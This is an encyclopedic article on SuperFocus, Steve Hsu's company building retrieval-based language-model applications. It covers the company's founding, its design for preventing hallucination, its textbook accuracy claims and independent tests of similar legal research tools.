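# SuperFocus: Steve Hsu's AI company and its claims about reliable language-model applications

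## The company, its founders and the problem of hallucination

SuperFocus (superfocus.ai) is a small software company in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The physicist Steve Hsu and Tushar Sheth, a lawyer and former White House adviser, founded it to build business applications on large language models (LLMs). LLMs, the neural networks behind ChatGPT and similar products, learn to read and write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. They sometimes produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no support in the information at hand. SuperFocus tries to prevent hallucinations by making the model answer from an "attached memory", Hsu's term for a separate store of documents that the customer has approved.

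Most public information about the company comes from Hsu, who has discussed it on his podcast and blog and on other people's shows since early 2023.

### The founders and the AI tutor

Hsu teaches theoretical physics and computational mathematics at Michigan State University, where he was once senior vice president for research and innovation. According to the biography he attaches to his podcast, Manifold, he also studied at Caltech and Berkeley, was a junior fellow at Harvard and held faculty posts at Yale and the University of Oregon. Before SuperFocus, he founded SafeWeb, an internet-security business, and Genomic Prediction, which sells genetic tests for screening embryos.

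Sheth is the chief executive. According to a speaker biography from the Embedded Vision Summit, an industry conference, he has degrees in engineering and law from the University of Michigan. He practised law in New York, at the firm Simpson Thacher & Bartlett and at the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, and was a political appointee in the Obama White House.

The idea for a company came from Sheth, Hsu told the podcaster Justin Grammens in a 2023 interview, *Steve Hsu - Solving the Hallucination Problem*. Sheth had worked on education and innovation policy in government, and then wanted to turn recent advances in AI into something useful to ordinary people. He first proposed a tutor for children. As they discussed it, he and Hsu agreed they would have to deal with hallucination first, since nobody could trust a tutor that makes things up.

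That decision more or less changed the company's purpose. A method that restricts a tutor to its textbook can also restrict a support agent to a product manual, and businesses needed this too. By the time Hsu spoke to Grammens, he was describing SuperFocus as mainly a builder of "enterprise GPT", meaning LLM applications for large companies.

### When the company began

Published sources disagree on when SuperFocus was founded. *SuperFocus*, a short profile in the Michigan business magazine DBusiness, gives 2020, as does *Save $10-20K in Bookkeeping Fees With Puzzle* (Robinson, 2023), a customer story from the firm whose accounting software SuperFocus uses. Hsu's own statements point to a later start. In *ChatGPT, LLMs, and AI*, a Manifold episode of 2 February 2023, he said that how to stop hallucination had occupied him for the "better part of 2022" and that the startup was still in stealth.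 A few months later he told physicists at Oxford that he had "just co-founded" it. In a Christmas Eve blog post, *Peace on Earth, Good Will to Men 2023*, Hsu (2023) wrote that 2023 "saw the founding" of SuperFocus.

The two sources for 2020 carry less weight than two independent ones would, because both may have got the date from the founders. DBusiness says the company information it receives is unverified, and a vendor's customer story very likely repeats what the customer told the vendor. The dates would all fit if somebody registered a company in 2020, work on hallucination started in 2022, and the business took its present form in 2023. This is a guess, which incorporation papers would settle.

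Hsu says that SuperFocus was working on hallucination before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the whole industry took up the problem. The February 2023 episode gives his claim some support, because barely two months after ChatGPT's release he could already describe a working system and tests of it on college textbooks.

Hsu also told Grammens that the early start had led to patent filings. He said the patent office might grant some of the claims, but that in his experience patents are seldom decisive in software. An automated summary of a podcast, *The difference between early and late AI adopters* (2025), says that the company patented its method before the general technique became well known, but Hsu's 2023 remarks show only that it had filed for patents.

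### Staff and investors

In the same 2023 interview, Hsu said the company had a staff of ten AI engineers and had raised "millions of dollars in venture capital". He claimed to have had no trouble raising money, though investors would not offer a company like his the billion-dollar valuations they gave to builders of the underlying models. DBusiness lists ten employees in total and gives no revenue figure.

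According to Robinson, Sheth handled much of the operations and fundraising himself and kept the books in several Google Sheets until the company's growth in early 2023 made that unworkable.

Hsu said that one investor, which he did not name, was a fund based in the Philippines with close ties to the call-centre industry there. Sheth's conference biography describes SuperFocus as a seed-stage company (one at the earliest stage of outside investment) and lists Cercano Management, Trust Ventures and Metaplanet among its backers. None of these accounts gives the sum raised or a valuation.

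### Why language models make things up

Hsu's explanation of hallucination starts from the way developers train a model. They show it a run of *n* words from real text and have it estimate, for every word in its vocabulary, the probability that this word comes next:

P(word *n*+1 | word 1, word 2, …, word *n*)

Training adjusts the billions of internal connections in a language model until the model's probabilities for the next word match what follows in the training text. To write an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

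A model predicts text better if its connections encode facts. Hsu estimated in February 2023 that a large model holds at least hundreds of gigabytes of memorised information. But the model is trained to produce plausible continuations, and these can be wrong. In Hsu's simplest example, a model with no access to an airline's fares is asked the price of a ticket from Minneapolis to New York. It can still produce a reasonable-looking number, because such sentences usually contain a number of about that size.

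In his other stock example, someone asked ChatGPT what Einstein said about fools. It answered with a single quotation that began with a well-known line about the world being a dangerous place to live, which Hsu takes to be genuine, and ended with a sentence about fools that Einstein never said. The false sentence is harder to spot because it follows a real one. A physicist in the Oxford audience asked whether the model would correct itself if asked whether the quotation was literal. Hsu replied that it might say yes or no, and that it had been known to back down when a user objected, so asking the model again is a poor check.

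Hsu also blames hallucination on falsehoods in the training text, much of which comes from the internet. Cleaner text would presumably remove some of these errors, but it would do little about the Einstein case, where the model filled a gap with something merely plausible.

Many others share Hsu's basic diagnosis. *Generative A.I.'s hallucination problem* (Lazzaro, 2023), an August 2023 newsletter for Fortune magazine, also traced hallucination to the way these tools work. Hallucination is a business risk too. Fortune later reported that an Air Canada chatbot had told customers about a refund policy that did not exist.

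Whether better models alone would solve the problem was more open to dispute. Hsu had known some of OpenAI's founders for years, and he recalled telling them that they would not eliminate hallucination while next-word prediction remained the training goal. They told him to wait for GPT-4. When it came out in March 2023, he read OpenAI's own technical report as vindication. At Oxford he put GPT-4's hallucination rate at 20 to 30 per cent on the report's tests, and he told Grammens that the model was 80 or 85 per cent accurate and that a business needs 99 per cent or more.

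Those figures are for one model from early 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. Hsu seems to have adjusted his argument. By April 2025, if the automated summary is accurate, he accepted that newer models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were more accurate over long documents, but maintained that a model that starts from a false premise still needs an outside source of truth to detect the error. This claim is narrower than his 2023 claim and probably easier to defend.

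Two common remedies for hallucination, fine-tuning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), come up whenever Hsu explains his own. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples from one domain, which changes the model's internal weights. RAG fetches relevant passages from a collection of documents and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. Hsu told Grammens that SuperFocus may fine-tune models so that they handle a customer's vocabulary well, but that this "doesn't solve the problem", because a fine-tuned model can still hallucinate. SuperFocus's attached memory is much closer to RAG.

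### How the pitch changed

Hsu did not name the company in the February 2023 episode. Its product nearest to launch was a website where students could question an AI that answered from their own introductory textbooks. Other uses he imagined included a research assistant that could search a year of The Economist and a shopping adviser that relied only on reviews the user trusted. He mentioned customer service last, as another "obvious" application, though he already expected it to replace a lot of human labour in the Philippines and India.

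By the time of Hsu's Oxford lecture, which he released that spring as episode 35 of Manifold, the startup was called SuperFocus and he was making a bolder claim about it. He said it had "largely solved" hallucination and that nobody else was claiming as much, except perhaps a few other startups. Most of the lecture explained neural networks to physicists, and only a small part was about the company. SuperFocus now used textbooks mostly as test material, and Hsu also described a commercial example, an assistant that looks up booking procedures for the staff of a travel-management company.

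Soon afterwards Hsu recorded an episode with three SuperFocus engineers, whom he introduced only as Ryan, Jordan and Rahul. They spent much of it on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Rahul argued that a small model with a mediocre general ranking may beat the large ones at a single narrow task after fine-tuning. Hsu agreed, and he had a commercial reason to. Since February he had been predicting that large models would become a commodity, with many suppliers competing on price, and that companies building applications on them would do well. If he was right, a firm of ten engineers did not need a large model of its own. He later told Grammens that SuperFocus could plug in Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2.

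By the time of the Grammens interview, the company had completed its turn to business customers. It was running pilots, and Hsu talked mostly about what he called the "nitty gritty" engineering needed to turn a demonstration into a product that a large firm will accept. Education still appeared in some of the publicity. The Sunday Times' *SuperFocus.ai's Stephen Hsu*, an undated podcast episode, covers "AI study buddies" as well as an army of AI workers. But none of Hsu's blog posts about SuperFocus between November 2023 and May 2024 mentions a product for students.

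Those posts are largely about call centres. In December 2023 Hsu flew to Manila to demonstrate the software to outsourcing companies, and in *SuperFocus, AI, and Philippine Call Centers* (2024) he posted photographs of possible office space there. Three weeks later he followed up with a demonstration of the system speaking aloud. He wrote that the company had first looked at voice technology about six months earlier, when it had not seemed ready, and had looked again because customers were interested. In May 2024 he announced in *Information Processing (this blog) has moved to Substack!* (2024) that he would post only on Substack.

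Hsu's wording grew stronger over the same period. In February 2023 he said the startup's methods would "reduce or minimize" hallucination. By December he said the attached memory "solves the hallucination problem", and in March 2024, when he promoted the Grammens interview on his blog, he said it "eliminates hallucinations". None of the blog posts offers a new measurement to justify the change.

In April 2025 Hsu was the guest on Exponential View's *The difference between early and late AI adopters* (2025), a podcast by the technology analyst Azeem Azhar. The product was now an AI agent, software that carries out a task instead of only answering questions, and the episode's notes advertise agents that can take over 80 to 90 per cent of call-centre calls. Sheth's undated conference biography similarly describes "superhuman AIs" that "decide and act". But Hsu was more cautious about tail risk,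 the chance of a rare but costly error that shows up only across large numbers of conversations. He said that the public does not appreciate how much statistical testing it takes to measure that risk before a company lets such a system work alone. This account is more believable than the previous year's slogan and hard to square with it, since a vendor whose software had eliminated hallucination would have less to test for.

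The need for custom engineering hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 Hsu told Grammens that every customer needed some, though he hoped that the third travel company to sign up could swap its documents into code written for the first two. In 2025, in a remark that the automated summary reproduces, he said that SuperFocus still had to "exquisitely architect and test the system for the customer". This work limits how many customers a company of this size can take on at once.

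Hsu's host biography in the show notes to Manifold's *Razib Khan at Manifest 2026* still lists SuperFocus.ai among his startups, but this doesn't show how much business the company is doing.

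## How the attached memory works

SuperFocus uses a language model to handle language and gets the facts from elsewhere. In the February 2023 episode of Manifold, Hsu called the software that enforces this split a wrapper, and compared it to a "non-linear input and output filter". The wrapper processes a user's question before it reaches the model and the model's reply before it reaches the user. It may also modify a reply and feed it back to the model, so one question can lead to several calls to the model. Engineers call a filter linear if its effect on two signals together is the sum of its effects on each. The wrapper is not linear, since changing one word in a question can bring up a completely different document.

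Hsu gave Grammens the example of a customer on a phone company's website who asks whether a plan works in Italy and what it will cost. The AI replies that the plan includes unlimited data and roaming there. Hsu named Verizon as the phone company but said that SuperFocus was not working with it.

### Preparing the corpus

The customer, here the phone company, first supplies the approved documents, called the corpus. In the 2023 pilots, customers uploaded these to the cloud and SuperFocus's engineers built the AI around them. A phone company would already have most of the material on its website, and perhaps in a binder of questions and answers for training call-centre staff. The corpus can also include tables. For an airline, Hsu imagined a corpus containing the booking policies and a table of every flight, price and seat.

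The software cuts the documents into short passages, or chunks, and turns each one into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that places the passage's meaning at a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where passages on similar subjects lie close together. Directions in the space carry meaning too. In Hsu's illustration, subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Many retrieval systems measure how close a question *q* is to a passage *d* by the cosine of the angle between them:

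similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖)

The result is close to 1 when the two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. Hsu did not specify which measure SuperFocus uses. In February 2023, he said that preparing a corpus took almost no time and that the largest the company had tried was roughly 10,000 pages.

G2's product listing, *SuperFocus Reviews*, describes setup as "requiring only the upload of company content". Hsu says each deployment also needs custom engineering, so the upload is at best the customer's share of the work. He also encourages customers to do some writing. A manufacturer with only a product manual could spend a day or so writing a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), or ask its call centre which questions are most common. Hsu doubts that people have ever asked more than about a thousand different types of question about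 any one smartphone.

A prepared FAQ helps because a customer's question usually resembles another question more than a paragraph of a manual. The stored answer is also complete, so the model does not have to piece it together from several pages. A keyword search often misses the right FAQ entry when the customer words the question differently, but a language model can recognise fifty phrasings of the same question.

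Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later. If the phone company changes its Italian roaming terms in June and leaves the May leaflet in the corpus, the customer will get the wrong price even if every later step works perfectly. Hsu's account assumes that the company keeps its website up to date. Chunking can also cause errors, for instance by separating "free roaming in Europe" from "except on the basic plan". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Memory in Large Language Models*, that poor chunking brings irrelevant documents into answers. They add that when sources conflict, a system needs explicit rules for reconciling them or refusing to answer.

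### From the question to the prompt

When the customer's question arrives, one or more small language models interpret it. Hsu told his Oxford audience that SuperFocus trained these models itself to do specific tasks reliably in one narrow domain. They break the question into parts, in this case whether the plan covers Italy and what the charge is. They also have to identify which plan "this plan" refers to. If the customer named it three messages ago, the software may lose track. In February 2023, Hsu said that user feedback would expose this kind of lapse and help to fix it.

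The software then fetches the passages that best match each part. It could easily pick the wrong ones. For example, a page about calling Italy from home may contain all the words in a question about using a phone in Italy but not answer it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the accuracy of the final answer depends heavily on whether this search finds the relevant material, and re-sorting the candidates in a second pass often improves it.

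Another piece of code puts the question and the passages into a prompt, with an instruction to answer using only the information supplied. Hsu stressed to Grammens that this prompt "actually includes the answers". For the Italian question, the main model would receive a passage listing Italy among the countries where the plan includes data, and would only have to put the answer into a sentence.

Hsu told the physicists that, besides the language models, the system contained "lots of hard coded old style software". He also discussed other developers' work on connecting GPT to the mathematics program Mathematica. He said models handle mathematical questions much better when a separate program does the calculation and gives them the result. The same reasoning would apply to calculating the total roaming charge for a nine-day holiday from a daily rate.

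### Writing and checking the reply

The main model now writes the answer. It can still make mistakes by using its training text instead of the passage it was given, since that text included many phone plans, some of which charged for roaming in Italy. SuperFocus's engineers saw a subtle case of this when they tested the system on a psychology textbook. The book contains little about Freud and Jung's relationship, but novelists and playwrights have written a lot about it, and a model without the wrapper's restraints would add some of that material. Hsu treats even a true addition as a fault if it comes from outside the corpus, which makes sense for a business that has approved only the corpus.

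A model is more likely to miss the right passage in a longer prompt. Zhang and colleagues report that models make poorer use of material in the middle of a long input, even when the whole input fits in the context window.

Another language model checks the reply before the customer sees it. This checker searches the corpus independently and compares what it finds with the draft. If something does not match, it can return the draft to the main model with a proposed correction, and this exchange may repeat. It can also stop an accurate but unsuitable reply, such as one that contains swearing. Hsu compared the arrangement to the New Yorker magazine, with the main model as a brilliant writer who sometimes works while high, a small model as the editor who keeps him on the subject, and the checker as the fact-checker.

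SuperFocus's checker can do less than a magazine's fact-checker, who can phone a source. It has only the corpus, so it would approve the price in the May leaflet. It may also repeat the first search's mistake and confirm an answer about calls from home. Checkers can introduce errors of their own too. Zhang and colleagues note that models acting as judges are swayed by the order in which they see answers and tend to prefer their own output. The evidence concerns models that score other models in tests, but this preference would matter wherever the same model both writes and checks.

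If the corpus has nothing relevant, the system should abstain. Hsu told Grammens that a reply admitting this, and perhaps inviting the customer to rephrase, is "perfectly acceptable", although how readily the software gives one depends on the version. Deciding when to abstain is difficult. Suppose the customer also plans a day trip to San Marino, an independent state surrounded by Italy, and the roaming page doesn't mention it. The passage about Italy will look like a close match, so software that accepts loose matches will use it to answer the San Marino question. If the software requires very close matches, it will reject questions that the corpus does cover.

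Users of the textbook version could catch some of these errors by clicking an arrow beside the word "sources" and reading the passage the answer was based on, but telephone callers cannot check answers this way.

### How errors multiply

A reply is right only if several steps all go right, so small error rates add up. To take purely illustrative numbers, suppose the software finds the right passage 97 per cent of the time, and the model uses a right passage correctly 98 per cent of the time. Then:

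P(right answer) = P(right passage) × P(correct use, given the right passage) = 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95

About one answer in twenty is wrong, although each step looks reliable by itself. If the passage is also out of date one time in a hundred, only about 94 per cent of answers are right. Hsu's standard for business use is at least 99 per cent. A system with two equally reliable steps would meet that standard only if each step succeeded about 99.5 per cent of the time.

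The checker is supposed to close this gap. Suppose, again for illustration, that it catches 60 per cent of the wrong answers and mistakenly blocks 2 per cent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 questions, customers would get about 932 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the system would withhold the other 48. About 98 per cent of the delivered answers would be right. To raise that share to 99 per cent, the checker would have to catch roughly four in five wrong answers, which would be hard if it searches the same documents in the same way as the earlier steps.

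A single accuracy figure can mislead, because a system can raise its accuracy on the answers it delivers by refusing more questions. A call centre would then have to pass more callers to human staff.

### Why SuperFocus keeps facts out of the weights

Fine-tuning a model on the phone company's own documents would not give it anywhere to look up the Italian price, although it looks like a simpler solution. A physicist at Oxford suggested, and Hsu seems to have agreed, that a model trained on the corpus would still use its words "in a statistical way" and so bring back the hallucination problem.

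Fine-tuning also has practical drawbacks. When a price changes, the owner of an attached memory can replace a document, but the owner of a fine-tuned model has to retrain it or try to edit the fact inside it. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated edits can disturb unrelated facts. A fine-tuned model also has no source passage to show.

Hsu was fairly confident that his architecture could match the nurses on a medical telephone helpline if its corpus came from an authority such as the Mayo Clinic. He would not let a language model do the job on its own, even after fine-tuning.

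Some researchers are trying the opposite approach, training facts into the model itself. *Getting the Facts Right*, a newsletter item, describes a method from Johnny Li and colleagues at the company Lamini that trains a model on particular facts until it picks the correct answer every time. The newsletter discloses that AI researcher Andrew Ng invested in Lamini. In a workshop for software engineers, Jack Morris compared storing knowledge in a model's weights with retrieving it, and covered "catastrophic forgetting", the loss of old abilities when a model learns new material. In *Beyond the model*, a Stanford lecture, Katanforoosh gave the topic the heading "Fine-Tuning: Proceed with Caution".

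### The cost in time

Every extra step adds latency, the delay between question and reply. Hsu told Grammens that once the system worked well, his engineers noticed it had become slow and had to start making it faster. A few seconds may not matter on a website, but according to the automated summary of the 2025 podcast *The difference between early and late AI adopters*, software on a phone call has less than two seconds to detect speech, reason and produce a spoken answer before the conversation feels unnatural.

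A hypothetical example shows how little time that leaves. If the system takes 0.4 seconds to detect and transcribe the speech, 0.3 to interpret the question and fetch passages, 0.6 to write the reply, 0.3 to check it and 0.3 to start speaking, the total is 1.9 seconds. If the checker rejects the draft, a second round of writing and checking raises the total to 2.8. Systems often hide delay by starting to speak while the model is still writing, but this one can't, because the claims must be checked before the caller hears them.

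Other companies face the same constraint. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Will Create Abundance and Transform Customer Experience*, an interview with the head of the contact-centre company Cresta, describes the challenge of coordinating more than 20 models in real time. NVIDIA's *From RAG to Richness* credits another start-up, Contextual AI, with reducing latency by sending fewer requests between the retrieval software and the language model. SIMBA's *AI Support Agents for Customer Service* advertises spoken replies in under a second. Such figures are hard to compare with Hsu's limit without knowing how much checking each reply gets.

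### Comparison with RAG, and the patent question

The core of this design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Patrick Lewis and colleagues named in 2020. The question about Italy goes through indexing, retrieval and fusion, the stages that Zhang and colleagues list for RAG.

The word "memory" is common in this research. Zhang and colleagues classify outside document stores as "external memory". They say researchers disagree about whether documents in a RAG system belong in that category or in "contextual memory", which covers whatever is in the model's context as it works. In SuperFocus's case, the roaming leaflet is in external storage, and a passage from it becomes context when the software copies that passage into the prompt.

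SuperFocus adds the checker, the strict rule against outside knowledge, and the small models that interpret the question. Other companies' systems have similar parts. Webex's *Building AI Agents that get knowledge retrieval right, every time* describes a RAG system for contact centres that also deals with ambiguous questions, document preparation and latency. The technology writer Robert Cringely makes almost the same founding claim as Hsu. In an essay quoted in Slashdot's *Tech Pundit Cringely Co-Founds Startup '2Brains Inc' to Solve LLM Hallucinations*, he wrote that his company set out in 2022, before ChatGPT, to separate generating language from retrieving and verifying facts.

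This makes a broad patent on the idea unlikely. According to the 2025 summary, SuperFocus arrived at the idea before the term RAG was widely used. That could be right in a narrow sense, since most businesses probably first heard of RAG after ChatGPT appeared, but Lewis and colleagues had published both the method and the name about two years before Hsu started work on hallucination. Hsu spoke only of filings in the Grammens interview, and neither the interview nor the summary gives a patent number, title or filing date. The United States normally publishes applications 18 months after filing, so the patent office's records should show any that the company pursued, unless it asked to keep them unpublished.

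Other companies hold patents on related designs. PatSnap, a patent-analysis company, describes one belonging to Cure AI that combines refining users' queries with searching embeddings, and another from Unlikely Artificial Intelligence for fact-checking a model's output before the user sees it. Both are fairly specific. The second, for example, applies only when the model's output is in a particular machine-readable language. Any patent granted to SuperFocus would probably be about as narrow.

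Hsu told Grammens that the real obstacle for competitors was the difficult engineering, although a large company that bought SuperFocus might value the patents for use against rivals. On this evidence, SuperFocus was early to combine known parts for business customers and strict about confining answers to the corpus, but it did not invent the underlying method.

### Long prompts and models that search for themselves

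Developers now have alternatives that were weak or unavailable when SuperFocus started. One is to skip retrieval and put the whole corpus in the prompt. The essay *You Exist In The Long Context* describes a role-playing game that a model runs from the text of a book. It attributes the result mainly to the growth of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

Long prompts work best on the small, well-defined subjects that Hsu considers ideal for an attached memory, which is awkward for SuperFocus. An FAQ with a thousand entries of 150 words each comes to 150,000 words, which many current models can accept in a single prompt. The phone company would then not have to worry about the software fetching the wrong page. It would still need current documents, a check on the reply and a rule for when not to answer, and the model would have more text to process for every question.

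According to AI Engineer, which organised a 2025 conference where Morris spoke, he argued that fitting a very large input into a model and reasoning well over it are separate problems. Industrial collections can run to billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and Morris considered neither problem solved at anything close to that scale. He estimated that more than half the room raised their hands when he asked who worked with RAG every week.

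The other alternative, agentic search, lets the model choose a query, read the results and decide whether to search again. For the trip to Italy, it might open the plan's page, find a reference to a separate table of roaming charges and then look there. SuperFocus's 2023 design already allowed some repetition, but programmers had largely fixed the sequence of steps in advance. A model that chooses its own steps is more likely to recover from a bad first search. Its output can also look more thorough than it is. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) worries that tools which gather several searches into a "report" give a misleading impression of the quality of the research. On a phone call, all the searches have to fit into the same two seconds.

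## What supports the accuracy claims

The main evidence SuperFocus has offered for its accuracy is a test on college textbooks. Hsu described it in the February 2023 episode of Manifold and again a few months later in his Oxford lecture.

### The textbook test

SuperFocus tested its software on the most popular textbooks in introductory psychology, biology, world history and government. It used one book at a time as the corpus, or sometimes several, which gave the software a thousand pages or more to answer from. The engineers asked it the books' own end-of-chapter questions, such as how Watson applied Pavlov's principles to learned fears. A person then compared each answer with the passages the software had cited. To pass, an answer had to be correct and use only what was in the book.

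Hsu has reported the score in several ways. In February 2023 he said "what seems to be a hundred percent" and, a minute or so later, "pretty close to a hundred percent". At Oxford he said "99% plus". DBusiness reported "100 percent accuracy", which it attributed to the founders and did not verify. The difference is large at the scale of a call centre, where a 1 per cent error rate means 10,000 wrong answers in a million.

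Hsu's descriptions leave out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. He did not give the number of questions, the titles of the books or a score for each subject. He also did not say how the graders treated refusals and partly correct answers, or whether the engineers had already used the same questions to improve the software.

The most serious omission is a comparison with an ordinary language model that hasn't been given the textbook. The contents of a popular psychology textbook also appear all over the internet, so such a model could probably have answered many of the chapter questions. If it would have scored 70 per cent, the attached memory greatly improved accuracy; if it would have scored 97, the memory improved accuracy little, though it may still have kept outside material out of the answers. Testing the same model with simple retrieval and no checker would also help,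 by showing what SuperFocus's own engineering adds.

Chapter questions are also fairly easy for a system of this kind, because textbook writers design them to be answerable from the chapter. They hardly test whether the software can detect that an answer is missing. Hsu mentioned a harder version, in which the AI uses one psychology textbook to answer questions from another, but he gave no separate score for it.

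Companies can disclose more than this without giving away their product. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), a paper about the enterprise-software company FlowX, has a title as bold as any of Hsu's slogans. It reports a test of a simplified version of FlowX's checking method on RAGTruth, a public collection of AI answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. The cut-off for abstaining was chosen using 15,090 of those answers and kept unchanged for the other 2,700. Anyone can repeat the test with the released code, but it doesn't settle how well FlowX's actual product works, because the product contains more than the simplified version.

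### What a perfect score can show

Suppose the textbook score really was perfect. If a system's true error rate is *p*, the probability that it answers *n* independent questions without a mistake is:

P(no errors) = (1 − *p*)^*n*

The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean run, (1 − *p*)^*n*, falls to 0.05. Any higher error rate would produce a clean run less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

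| Questions answered with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong answers per million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A perfect score on a textbook with 15 chapters and 20 questions per chapter, or 300 questions in all, would only just establish the 99 per cent accuracy that Hsu says businesses need. Perfect scores on four such books would lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.25 per cent, or 2,500 wrong answers in a million single-question calls. If the system got three of the 300 questions in one book wrong, a score of 99 per cent, the upper bound would be about 2.6 per cent.

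Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but one badly divided chapter could cause wrong answers to several questions. It also applies only to questions of the kind tested, which professors wrote about chapters. Those questions lack the problems of real calls, in which people mumble, ask two things at once and misremember which plan they bought.

For a business, the cost of an error matters as well as its frequency. A wrong figure for a phone's weight is a nuisance, but promising a refund that the company doesn't offer could be expensive. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a ruinous mistake occurs in fewer than one call in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 test calls without one. SuperFocus checked the textbook answers by hand, but no one is going to do that for 300,000 calls. A company could have software mark the answers, or run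 the system under human supervision and count the mistakes, but the results would only partly carry over if the model or corpus changed.

Hsu appears to understand this well. The automated summary of *The difference between early and late AI adopters* reproduces his 2025 point about how much statistical testing tail risk requires. That point is correct, and it applies to his own textbook result, because a few hundred or even a few thousand chapter questions could not have measured the risks he described two years later.

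### Independent tests of the same method

The closest thing to an outside check on Hsu's approach is a study of legal software. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three RAG products that answer lawyers' questions from the databases of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The vendors had made claims much like Hsu's. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters had bought, said its assistant "does not make up facts" because it had to answer from reliable sources or not answer at all. LexisNexis said its system put every prompt through at least five checkpoints.

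The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a conclusion. Eighty were general research questions, 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. People with legal expertise graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, re-marked 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85 per cent of the time.

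Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 per cent of its answers accurate and 17 per cent hallucinated. The rest were incomplete, meaning the system refused to answer or gave no source. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42 per cent of questions and hallucinated on 33 per cent. With 202 questions, the margin of error on the 17 per cent figure is about five points either way, so even the best product had an error rate far above 1 per cent.

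The third product, Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, is the closest to SuperFocus's design because it answers only from guides written by the company's own lawyers. This small, trusted corpus made it refuse often, and it gave incomplete answers to 62 per cent of the questions, but it still hallucinated on more than one in six.

Some of the mistakes would be hard for a user to notice. Several times, Westlaw's tool cited a real case but stated the opposite of what the court had decided. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered a real case by a different judge. The researchers suspect the search matched the name to a short court order that used the word "judge" nine times and had a plaintiff named William Luther.

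Law is a harder subject than phone plans, which limits what the study can show about SuperFocus. Courts overrule one another, the right answer may depend on the state, and some questions have no settled answer. A phone company's price list has none of these problems, so a customer service system with an attached memory could well make far fewer errors. But the study does refute the general argument, made by both the vendors and Hsu, that a system cannot hallucinate if it has to answer from approved documents.

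The results are also getting old. The *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the peer-reviewed version by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, but the tests date from March to May 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the researchers tested it. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal-research website LLRX, advises caution for this reason.

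Newer work shows that accuracy is difficult to measure. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested three ways of repairing unsupported claims in 916 answers and used three AI models to judge the results. After the repair method that allowed the most rewriting, one judge, Qwen, still labelled 65.2 per cent of the answers hallucinatory, 28 points lower than for the unrepaired answers. Another, Gemma, labelled 97.7 per cent hallucinatory, only 1.5 points lower. These percentages don't show how often RAG systems fail in ordinary use, but the gap between the judges means that an accuracy figure from an automatic grader is weak evidence unless somebody has checked the grader. SuperFocus at least avoided this problem by using people as graders.

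Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting, according to all three judges, but it also removed some true material. In one answer, a single claim combined an unsupported date with a correct statement about the length of a prison sentence, so deleting the claim removed both. SuperFocus's checker can send a draft back for revision, so its engineers presumably face the same trade-off.

Hsu has also used one model to check another in his own physics research, which was not a SuperFocus product. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, derived a condition for deciding when nonlinear versions of quantum theory, in which the laws of motion depend on the system's current state, conflict with relativity. *Physics Letters B* published the paper after peer review. In a blog post, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu credits the main idea to OpenAI's GPT-5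 and says that using separate model instances to generate and verify each step is more reliable than asking once. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the condition detects whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear, and so passes a theory that other physicists had ruled out 35 years earlier. Three leading models missed the error when he asked them to review the paper. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on “Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics”*, also rejects the paper's central claim. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, calls the idea neat and possibly useful but points to a 1994 result that undermines the formalism behind it. Hsu replied to Kajuri that the 1994 result concerns evolution between distant surfaces in spacetime and does not invalidate his local condition. In a comment on Oppenheim's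 blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be "more powerful than you think". If the critics are right, the generating and verifying models both missed the same error, which could also happen with SuperFocus's checker.

### Whether better models would be enough

In the 2023 interview with Grammens, Hsu predicted that models would improve but that improvement alone would "almost certainly" not solve hallucination. He gave the example of a shopper asking about an electric drill's battery capacity. He said customers would be "very mad" if the AI invented the number 15 per cent of the time, or even 5 per cent. He did not see how a business could get past 99 per cent accuracy without an architecture like his.

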